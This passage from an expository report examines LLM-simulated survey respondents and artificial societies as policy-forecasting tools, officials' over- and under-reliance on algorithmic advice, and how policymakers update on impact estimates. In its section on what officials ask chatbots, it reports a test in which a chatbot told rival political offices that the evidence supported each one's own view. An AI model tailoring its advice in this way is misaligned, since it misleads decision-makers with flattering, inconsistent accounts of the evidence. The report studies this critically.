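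Giving the model much more information about each person helps less than one might expect. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, built a simulated copy of each participant from answers to 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their copies. The copies were 75% accurate, about the same as copies based only on demographics, while random answers scored 63%. The correlation between people's answers and their copies' answers averaged about 0.2. The copies' answers varied less than people's on 94% of outcomes. Their average answer typically differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error one would expect from asking only eight to ten real people.

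Too little variety among simulated people matters whenever a policy's effect depends on how many people pass a threshold. If people need to be paid $100 on average to attend a training session, with a standard deviation of $40, and the amounts follow a bell curve, about 11% will attend for $50. Simulated people with the same average but a standard deviation of $10 will almost all stay away, and a city relying on them will conclude that a $50 payment is useless. CBO models individual households instead of one average household for the same reason.

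Training on real experiments appears to improve predictions. Ye, Huo and colleagues adapted Qwen3.6 using 63 earlier experiments. They rarely had individual answers, so they constructed artificial participants whose answers matched the published averages, spread and effects. The resulting model, Chiron, correctly predicted the direction of 90.5% of effects in the 15 experiments it had not trained on, and reduced the average error in effect size from 0.80 to 0.22 SD. It also correctly predicted 14 cases in which the real experiment had found no significant effect, while the other four models predicted between two and five. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, likewise improved predictions for unseen studies by training on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments.

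These results are promising, but Chiron's figure comes from only 25 effects in eight studies, and the underlying model may have read about some of them before the extra training. The figure is also more than twice GPT-6 Astra's average error of 0.098 SD when Vivalt asked it to forecast effects directly, although the two tests used different studies.

### From separate answers to societies

Many policies work partly through what people say to one another, which is missed when simulated people answer separately. Some researchers therefore let them interact. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale with foreign policy experiments. Groups of GPT-4o respondents either discussed a decision as equals or advised a leader who made the final choice. Changing the scenario had effects in the same direction as in human groups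 in five of six comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since random guessing would match at least five of six about 11% of the time. One scenario was also a version of a famous problem that frames a choice as lives saved or lives lost, and discussions of that problem were surely in GPT-4o's training data.

Others have built whole artificial societies. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* traces their growth from a simulated town of 25 residents, who organised social events and formed relationships, to a simulated social network with a million users. Agents in such a society read and remember what other agents say, so an error in how they respond can build up.

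If each household that installs a heat pump persuades 0.8 others on average to do the same, a scheme that starts with 100 early adopters leads to 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500 installations. If the simulated households are slightly easier to influence and each persuades 0.9 others, the forecast is 1,000, so an error of about an eighth in individual behaviour doubles the total. An error in this direction is quite possible, because in the simulation with a million users, agents followed other people's likes and dislikes more than humans do.

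In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (January 2026) proposed a simulated population for testing policies and tried it on Covid-19 restrictions in the United Arab Emirates. The population had ten residents, who did not interact. For each resident, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite received a profile, a date and an index from 0 to 100 of how strict the rules were, and gave the probability of activities such as going to work. The researchers averaged these probabilities and used Google data up to March 2021 to convert them into changes in visits to different kinds of place. They then tested the results against a statistical model that used past policies, on ten dates from October 2021 onwards.

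| Type of place | Statistical model, typical error | Simulated residents, typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.45 | 7.55 |
| Shops and recreation | 23.17 | 14.42 |
| Parks | 28.05 | 18.91 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.31 | 45.67 |
| Public transport | 38.72 | 52.55 |
| Home | 6.13 | 15.41 |
| Average | 32.47 | 25.75 |

Koaik and colleagues report an improvement of 20.7%. The entire improvement comes from workplaces, where the statistical model did remarkably badly. Without workplaces, the simulated residents' average error is 29.4 and the statistical model's is 24.9, so the simulation is 18% worse. The researchers also describe a simpler benchmark, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today, but give no results for it.

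Even a good score here would have tested only forecasts under the rules the government actually adopted. For other rules, Koaik and colleagues checked whether the answers made sense. On 15 April 2020 the index was 90, and 93% of people in the simulation stayed at home. With the index set to 60, the share was 73%, and at 100 it was 95%. Koaik and colleagues approved of these counterfactuals because the results were "monotonic and bounded", meaning that stricter rules kept more people at home and the increase levelled off near the top.

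Very different forecasts would pass the same check. A simulation in which 50% of people stayed at home under the looser rules would pass, and so would one in which 90% did. The share of people going out would rise from 7% to 50% in the first and from 7% to 10% in the second. That difference would matter greatly to a health minister, but the check can't detect it. Koaik and colleagues accept that their counterfactuals show plausible behaviour, "not causal effects".

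The simulated residents' answers are unlikely to reflect the rules' real effect, because rules were usually strict when people were also most afraid. As with Imperial's no-response scenario, the effects of voluntary caution can be wrongly attributed to the rules. The conversion from answers to visits also relies on past data, so it is open to the Lucas critique. A real test would need a measured effect, for instance from neighbouring districts that relaxed the same rule on different dates for administrative reasons.

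Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, illustrate the general problem with an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but they don't work as a person's mind does, so studying them wouldn't show which multiplications people find hard. Similarly, a simulation can reproduce a pattern, such as falling visits to shops, without reproducing its cause. Zhao and colleagues accept that this may be good enough for predictions that can be checked against outcomes. A new policy has no outcomes yet, so officials need reason to believe the simulation produces behaviour in roughly the way people do.

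### How researchers check artificial societies

Few builders of artificial societies had provided such a reason by early 2025. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking people whether the agents seemed believable or noting that the results resembled a known social pattern. Another seven used other checks only to supplement subjective ones. Some researchers had a language model judge how human the agents were.

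Researchers usually simulate a social network to find out how a change in its algorithm would affect users, but many tested their simulations against real data by checking whether the simulated posts read like real ones. A simulation could pass that test and still be wrong about when people share a post or leave an argument. Larooij and Törnberg ask instead for operational validity, meaning that a model is accurate enough in the respects that matter for its purpose.

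They also found that most studies relied on a single run, although language models can give different answers to the same prompt. If the share of users who become more extreme varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between one run with a new algorithm and one without it has a standard error of 14 points. Running each version 30 times reduces the standard error to 2.6 points.

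Running a simulation more times doesn't help if the result depends on an arbitrary choice that stays the same in every run. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Every player had the same personality, that of a strategist trying to earn as much as possible. The researchers wrote the description as a paragraph, a list or a table. With GPT-5.2, the choice of format alone changed the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points. It changed another model's rate by only 1 point.

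They propose that researchers vary such details before drawing conclusions, including how agents remember events, who talks to whom and which model plays the agents. Simulations used only to suggest ideas need a light audit, while those used to recommend a policy need the strictest, though passing an audit doesn't prove that a simulation is accurate. For a policy, the audit should examine the estimated effect, which is the difference between outcomes with and without the policy. A new format may raise both outcomes by 30 points and leave the effect unchanged, or it may reverse the effect while the outcome levels look stable.

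### Predicting, ranking or exploring

Researchers disagree about what these simulations are good for. Koaik and colleagues consider their approach viable for simulating policies on transport, the environment and the economy. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* describes researchers who are optimistic because even rough methods have given promising results. Chiron improved on the model it was built from, which supports their view that better methods can help.

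Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, take nearly the opposite position. They see the most value in training games and in workshops where people explore a problem together, because agents in these settings mainly need to be engaging and believable. They accept simulations as a source of hypotheses if the results hold up when the wording and model change. They call precise forecasts of a policy's impact "methodologically unsupported", at least when the simulation uses ordinary language models with no other constraints on their behaviour.

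That judgement is reasonable for societies of agents, where a small change in a prompt can change the result greatly and hardly anybody has measured how far the forecasts miss the effects of real policies. It is too sweeping for respondents simulated separately, because researchers have compared their answers with hundreds of real effects. An official who wants to forecast how a message will affect opinion can use those comparisons to estimate how much to shrink the simulated effect and how large the remaining error may be.

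The case for using simulations to understand why something happens is weaker than it first appears. Traditional agent-based models follow a few written rules, so a researcher can change one rule and see what difference it makes. Larooij and Törnberg point out that nobody can trace a language model's choices in this way. Taillandier and colleagues suggest putting language models inside conventional simulations that fix the rest of the environment, but they warn that an impressive model of roads or markets can make the simulated people in it seem more credible than they are. If such a simulation suggests, for example, that a congestion charge might push traffic past a school, an official can still investigate that with traffic counts.

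The best-supported use of simulated respondents is choosing what to test on people. Li and Ji, Zhu and colleagues, and Bickley all recommend something like it, despite their different results. A ministry with eight draft letters and 8,000 people for a trial could drop the four letters that simulated respondents rank lowest and give each remaining letter twice as many readers. It might discard the best letter, especially if the drafts are similar, so it should keep any draft that its own staff strongly favour.

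Once the trial is under way, the ministry can also combine real and simulated answers. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) studies ways to do this without letting the model's errors bias the result. Suppose a model's simulation of 10,000 people gives an effect of 8 points. A trial with 400 real people gives 4.5 points, and the model's simulation of those same 400 gives 8.6. The model overestimated the effect among the trial participants by 4.1 points, so the combined estimate is 8 − 4.1 = 3.9 points.

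How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between individual people's answers and those of their simulated versions. With the best weighting and an unlimited number of simulated people, n real participants give as precise an estimate as n ÷ (1 − r²) real participants would alone. At a correlation of 0.7, the 400 people in the trial would be equivalent to 784. At the 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found for their detailed copies, they would be equivalent to 417, so the ministry would do better to recruit another 20 people.

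## Civil servants given algorithmic advice

Even an accurate forecast is useful only if officials give it the right amount of weight. Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong, under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right, and either can be deadly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. They were partly caused by faults in the Patriot missile's automated system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and the usual practice had been to default to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

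How often people agree with advice does not reveal either problem. Suppose three officials each receive the same 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right.

| Official | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100 |
| Ben | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| Chloe | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60 |

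Ana makes no mistakes, while Ben follows 80% of the wrong advice and rejects 20% of the right advice. A ministry that tracked only how often officials agreed with the advice would see no difference between them. Chloe would have done better by following every recommendation.

Someone can also agree with wrong advice because she had already made the same mistake. To tell whether the advice influenced her, researchers need to know what she thought before she saw it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject, 20 of which asked people to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterward.

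Automation bias is relying too heavily on an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. It includes acting on bad advice and missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting an algorithm that is better than one's own judgement.

### Three teachers and a score

Psychologists had found automation bias mainly in aviation and health care. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) looked for it in government decisions, with three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board that had three new teachers and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had produced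 the scores, and half read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants could not dismiss one teacher on both grounds. If they had automation bias, more of them would follow the score when it came from an algorithm.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
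|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In every group, between 77% and 89% of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment instead. Who had produced the score made no clear difference among citizens. With both citizen samples combined, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% the consultants, though given the margin of error, the true figure for the algorithm could be anywhere from about 8% to 15%. That rules out a large automation bias in this task but not a modest one. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants.

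These results don't show that participants gave the score the right weight, because the scenario never establishes which teacher would have done worst. Someone who believed the score was 95% accurate had a good reason to follow it. Yet picking a teacher at random would have matched the score a third of the time, about three times as often as the citizens did. The citizens may have relied too little on both the algorithm and the consultants.

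### Advice that fits a stereotype

The March 2020 experiment also tested for selective adherence, a tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. For about half of the participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc changed the lowest-scoring teacher's surname to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 47 of those who saw the Moroccan name followed the score (12.3%), compared with 35 of those who saw a Dutch name (8.6%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent.

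| Participants | Algorithm, Dutch name | Algorithm, Moroccan name | Consultants, Dutch name | Consultants, Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 10.6% | 11.6% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants | 5.9% | 2.7% | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that citizens follow both human and algorithmic advice selectively, because the difference between the two sources could be due to chance. But the name made a difference of only one point when the score came from an algorithm, so the experiment gives little support for selective adherence to algorithms in particular. The overall effect was significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and not after the researchers excluded people who had not read the task properly.

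The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan name, regardless of the source of the score.

The most likely reason is a scandal that broke just before the survey. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as high-risk, and staff then checked the flagged claims by hand. Nationality was one of the algorithm's criteria. The authority wrongly accused families of fraud, many of them with dual nationality, and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt. Parliament published a report called "Unprecedented Injustice" in December 2020, the government resigned in mid-January, and the survey began on 2 February.

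The data protection authority ruled that both the algorithm's selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. The manual checks therefore failed as a safeguard. Nobody has measured how much the officials were deferring to the algorithm and how much they were acting on their own prejudices.

A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a gap small enough to be chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as a sign that the scandal caused the distrust. The evidence is weak, because the implied gap among those who did know is roughly five points, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance too. The civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, since a panel linked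 to the government had invited them. Only a survey of civil servants from before the scandal could have shown whether it caused the distrust.

Even if the scandal caused the change, it did not necessarily improve the civil servants' judgement. The score in the experiment had nothing to do with childcare benefits, and they read the same claim of 95% accuracy as the citizens. Ministry staff who have just seen one model fail badly may also distrust a better one.

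### Aircraft, forecasters and index funds

Experiments with other tasks have produced different results. Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries decide within seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. An AI system or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. After AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most.

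Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias in people who know just enough about AI to be overconfident. But the recommendations were right or wrong at random, and the curve counts switches to right answers as well as switches to wrong ones. It measures reliance, so it has the same weakness as the agreement rate in the example of the three officials.

Kahn and colleagues did separate right advice from wrong when they gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 3.9% of the time and survey respondents 9.0%. These figures understate over-reliance because only about half of the recommendations were wrong. After adjusting for differences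 between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed 8.3% of wrong recommendations and survey respondents 18.2%.

They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of these rounds and the public in 45.1%, and they call this algorithm aversion. That is doubtful, because the AI was right only about half the time, so both groups would have had to reject almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The number of rounds suggests that the count includes rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

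Cadets are trained to use AI, which may explain why they followed bad advice less often than the public did. But they also took the survey three years later, and they were already better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds compared with the public's 52%.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was supposedly still in testing. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible in principle, and ministries should treat forecasting models the same way. But in this experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy, because chance determined which recommendations were right. A vendor's assurance that its model is thoroughly tested could mislead a ministry in the same way, so officials should ask for the test results.

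Forecasting experiments have found aversion more clearly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), however, described "algorithm appreciation", in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm.

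Chatbots can also be very persuasive. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had a significantly smaller effect. The chatbot was no less persuasive when people were told that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome.

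Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. The Dutch participants had a readable assessment beside each score and no time limit. People identifying aircraft had seven or ten seconds and sometimes an obscured picture, and they changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence after watching an algorithm make mistakes, but nobody in the Dutch experiments saw the algorithm make any. Pilots work every day with automation that is nearly always right, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials could also come to defer more if they use accurate systems for long enough.

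The form of the advice also matters, because a chatbot can respond to objections, unlike a score of 4. The Dutch results therefore offer some reassurance about a number in a briefing paper, but very little about a minister who spends an hour discussing a forecast with a chatbot.

### What officials ask chatbots

*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (April 2026) collects what is publicly known about governments' use of chatbots, mainly in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It was published by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated systems. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his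 role as minister. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said that he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording".

In the UK, *New Scientist* requested and obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. He asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. Ordinary officials also used Redbox, a chatbot built for the British civil service, which had more than 6,000 users sending 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. The government later began replacing it with commercial products.

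These cases show that officials use chatbots, but not that a chatbot changed any decision. None of the published prompts is a question about what a policy would cause. Kyle's question about small businesses comes closest, because he wanted an explanation that could guide a policy. The government rejected later requests for more prompts as "vexatious", so nobody outside it knows how typical his seven questions are.

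The best-known allegation that a government followed AI advice concerns the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced many of the rates, and found that several chatbots suggested the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the link "admittedly unprovable". The formula is simple enough that officials could have arrived at it themselves, and no prompt or document shows that they asked a chatbot, so the tariffs should not count as a known case.

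The idea of selective adherence is also harder to apply to chatbots, because they can adapt their advice to the person asking. In one of AlgorithmWatch's tests, a chatbot drafted replies to two German politicians who had asked what the evidence on AI regulation supports. It told the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right office that the evidence favoured caution, with "medium confidence" both times. AlgorithmWatch did not find this in every test. When a chatbot does adapt its advice in this way, an official who follows only the advice she likes will follow nearly all of it. Experiments on how policymakers change their beliefs in response to impact estimates test more directly how much they favour evidence that suits them.

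Over-reliance is harder to measure when officials use a chatbot than it was in the experiments. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points to the conversational form and the long, complex answers as reasons. An official may reject a chatbot's forecast but still adopt its list of options, which a count of accepted recommendations would miss.

### Deciding first and checking cheaply

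The simplest remedy is to have officials record their own judgement before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a survey of earlier work, reports that this reduces over-reliance. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) points out that measures to make people think harder have also led them to reject more good advice.

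The two effects can cancel out. Suppose an official receives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and follows 72 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. She makes 76 correct decisions. After she starts deciding before she sees the recommendation, she follows 66 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Her over-reliance has fallen from 80% to 50%, but she still makes 76 correct decisions.

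Recording a judgement before reading a forecast is worthwhile because it shows how much the forecast mattered. If an official expects a training programme to raise earnings by $1,000, reads a forecast of $3,000 and settles on $2,500, she has moved 75% of the way to the forecast. Researchers call this share the weight of advice. If she had not written down the $1,000, nobody could calculate the share later, and she might sincerely remember that she had expected $2,500 all along.

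In most experiments, explaining an AI's advice has left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought this might be because checking an explanation often takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

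The highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids, the route reduced over-reliance because checking whether it crossed a wall was much easier than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when people earned more for correct answers. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

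Explanations of policy forecasts are only partly like the highlighted route. An official can quickly check whether a microsimulation applied the right penalty to an uninsured adult earning $30,000, but not whether CBO was right about how strongly people respond to a mandate for reasons other than the penalty. That assumption can change the forecast far more. A clear explanation of the penalty calculation might even increase the official's confidence in the assumption.

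Fluent explanations from language models carry a similar risk. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contained contradictions. An official could therefore ask for the studies behind a forecast and open two or three of them, which takes much less work than making the forecast herself.

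Under-reliance needs a different remedy. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A ministry could let analysts adjust a model's forecast by up to 10% if they record the original figure and their reason for changing it. That might persuade a sceptical analyst to use the model, and the limit would prevent her from replacing its forecast with her own.

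Requiring a human to approve every decision is the most common official safeguard, but it is weak by itself. The OECD's *Applying Behavioural Science in the Italian Public Administration* cites an EU study of hiring in which people overseeing an AI system were as likely to follow its advice when it was unfair as when it was fair. AlgorithmWatch found that government guidelines often require human oversight without specifying what the human should look for. The UK's guidance, for example, is to "review and validate AI outputs". A reviewer could check a decision more thoroughly if the file contained the prompt, the official's earlier estimate and her reasons for changing it.

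### From single cases to policy forecasts

Nearly all of this evidence concerns single cases with quick answers, such as one teacher, one aircraft or one maze. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. None of the studies described here tested officials deciding whether to adopt a policy after receiving a forecast of its effects.

In the maze studies, researchers knew the right exit, so they could count how often people followed bad advice. But when CBO forecast that 13 million more people would be uninsured, nobody could tell at the time whether believing it was over-reliance, and even now nobody can say exactly. Officials also get little of the feedback that made Dietvorst's participants abandon a good algorithm. They may keep trusting a poor model for years because they never see it fail, or reject a good one because of a failure somewhere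 else.

Policy forecasts are usually off by some amount, not simply right or wrong. If a model predicts a gain of $3,000 and the true effect is $2,000, an official who had expected no gain would become more accurate by believing the model, but one who had expected $1,800 would become less accurate. Over-reliance therefore means giving a forecast more weight than its accuracy justifies, and measuring it requires knowing how accurate both the model and the official usually are.

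Researchers could measure how much weight officials give a model's forecasts by using randomised trials that have ended but whose results are not yet published. Several hundred officials would estimate each policy's effect. Half would write down an estimate, see the model's forecast and then revise their estimate. The other half would see the forecast before giving any estimate, to test whether deciding first helps. For some policies, the researchers would deliberately show a forecast that is too high or too low, and tell the officials afterwards. Once the trial results were published, the researchers could calculate how much weight officials gave the model and how much would have made their estimates most accurate.

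## Policymakers shown estimates of impact

Several teams have run a version of that experiment using findings from human research instead of a model's forecasts. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies. The rest were researchers or practitioners, such as staff of the two banks and aid agencies.

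Participants estimated how many percentage points a cash-transfer programme and a school-meals programme would add to school enrolment where 90% of children were already enrolled. They spread probability over a range of possible effects, so Vivalt and Coville could measure participants' certainty as well as their expectations. Participants then saw the results of two hypothetical studies, including one result that was randomly set two points above or below their own expectation. The results were also randomly assigned narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Afterwards, participants spread their probabilities again.

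Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the research. All three groups seemed to respond more to good news than to bad. The weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their initial estimate towards a new result as a share of the gap between them, was 0.17 higher for good news. But only 55% of the weights were between 0 and 1, so many participants overshot the new result or moved away from it. When Vivalt and Coville kept only the weights between 0 and 1, the difference shrank to 0.08, which could be due to chance.

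### The same forecast, precise and vague

The right weight depends on how precise the new estimate is. If errors follow a bell curve, it is

weight = P² ÷ (P² + F²),

where P is the typical error of the official's own estimate and F is the typical error of the forecast. Suppose she expects a training programme to raise earnings by $1,000 a year, with a typical error of $1,000, and then reads a forecast of $3,000.

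| Forecast | Right weight | What she should now expect | What she expects if she ignores precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000, typical error $500 | 0.8 | $2,600 | $2,000 |
| $3,000, typical error $2,000 | 0.2 | $1,400 | $2,000 |

Vivalt and Coville call this mistake variance neglect. In the last column, she gives both forecasts a weight of 0.5. If the programme is worth its cost only when it raises earnings by more than $1,800, she will fund it after seeing either forecast, though only the precise one justifies it. After the vague forecast she will also be too confident, because she will think her new estimate has a typical error of about $710 when it is about $1,120.

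The evidence that real officials do this is suggestive. When Vivalt and Coville compared people who saw wide and narrow intervals, only one of three versions of the test was statistically significant, though another method gave clearer results. They also simulated what a typical participant would believe after reading six studies of cash transfers. That participant's 95% interval would be 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2, and she would expect an effect of 4.5 points instead of 4.1.

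Participants did give uncertainty some weight. In another part of the survey, 308 people divided a small amount of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Wide intervals lowered the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, from an average of about 36%. Vivalt and Coville roughly estimate that the share would have fallen by 14.5 points if people had read the intervals correctly.

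Publishing ranges, as Manski wants CBO to do, may not be enough to make people give precision its proper weight. In a follow-up with online workers, Vivalt and Coville offered to sell people study results of varying precision. A rational buyer would have paid about 40 tokens for a result with an interval 5.3 points wide and 5 tokens for one 14.3 points wide. The workers offered 22 and 17. When they saw the equivalent sample size instead of an interval, they offered 26 and 15, which was closer to the rational amounts but still far off. They also paid more for a result with a 99% interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, so some probably didn't understand what an interval was. The workers were not officials, and about nine in ten failed the attention checks, so the results describe an unusually careful minority.

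A ministry could try the same translation with AI forecasts. Vivalt sees considerable scope for such forecasts to inform policy, but even well-calibrated intervals don't help a reader who skips them. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were typically about 0.12 SD from the true effect. A trial that splits about 280 people into two equal groups has a standard error of about 0.12 SD, so for policies like those in Vivalt's test, but only for those, a briefing could fairly describe the forecast as "about as precise as a trial with 280 people".

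### Ten times the impact for twice the money

An official who believes an estimate still has to decide how much the estimated impact is worth. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) showed US federal employees descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and asked for the highest cost at which they would support each one. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it changed the final outcome or only an intermediate one. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* reports a sample of 192 employees from 22 agencies.

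When a programme's impact rose by 1%, the employees' valuations rose by only about 0.33%. At that rate, someone who would pay $1 million to help 1,000 people for a year would pay $2.1 million to help 10,000, so the amount she would pay per person falls from $1,000 to about $210.

Some of this may be reasonable, since a department may gain something from launching a programme whatever its size, and its budget is limited. But Toma and Bell tested two decision aids that made valuations more responsive without telling the employees anything new about a programme's impact. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the figure from 0.33 to 0.59, and a calculator that converted total cost into annual cost per person raised it to 0.53. The amount for helping 10,000 people would then be about $3.9 million or $3.4 million, respectively. This suggests the employees had partly been struggling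 with the arithmetic.

Any budget office could afford to copy both aids, but they also make officials more responsive to wrong numbers. If a forecast is twice the true effect, as GPT-4's simulated survey effects were, an official with the original sensitivity of 0.33 will overpay by about 26%, and one using the side-by-side display will overpay by about 50%. A ministry should therefore correct a forecast for known exaggeration before entering it into the calculator.

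The size of a programme's effect seems to influence officials' choices much more than the quality of the evidence. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) asked 1,713 US city and county employees to choose between hypothetical programmes, each described by up to 15 randomly varied features.

| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 points |
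| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | +8.9 points |
| Fits existing processes | +5.4 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | +2.2 points (could be chance) |

Large effects were just as persuasive when the evidence came from a focus group. They also led the employees to rate a study's methods as more trustworthy, which Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect. Programmes with large effects were over 10 points more likely to be recommended when the effect was expressed as a percentage change than when it was expressed in percentage points or standard deviations. For example, if the share of residents paying on time rises from 2% to 3%, a vendor can truthfully report a 50% increase instead of an increase of one percentage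 point.

Only 0.7% of the employees whom Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and their choices had no real consequences, so the exact figures may not apply to officials in general. The pattern is still a reason for caution about AI forecasts, because officials may find an exaggerated forecast from a poor model more credible than a modest one from a good model.

### Brazilian mayors and American cities

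The results differ when officials make real decisions. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian local governments. In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, could trade lottery tickets for the result of a trial of an early-childhood programme. The lottery prize was a trip to the United States, and on average the officials gave up 45 of their 100 tickets, worth roughly $36.

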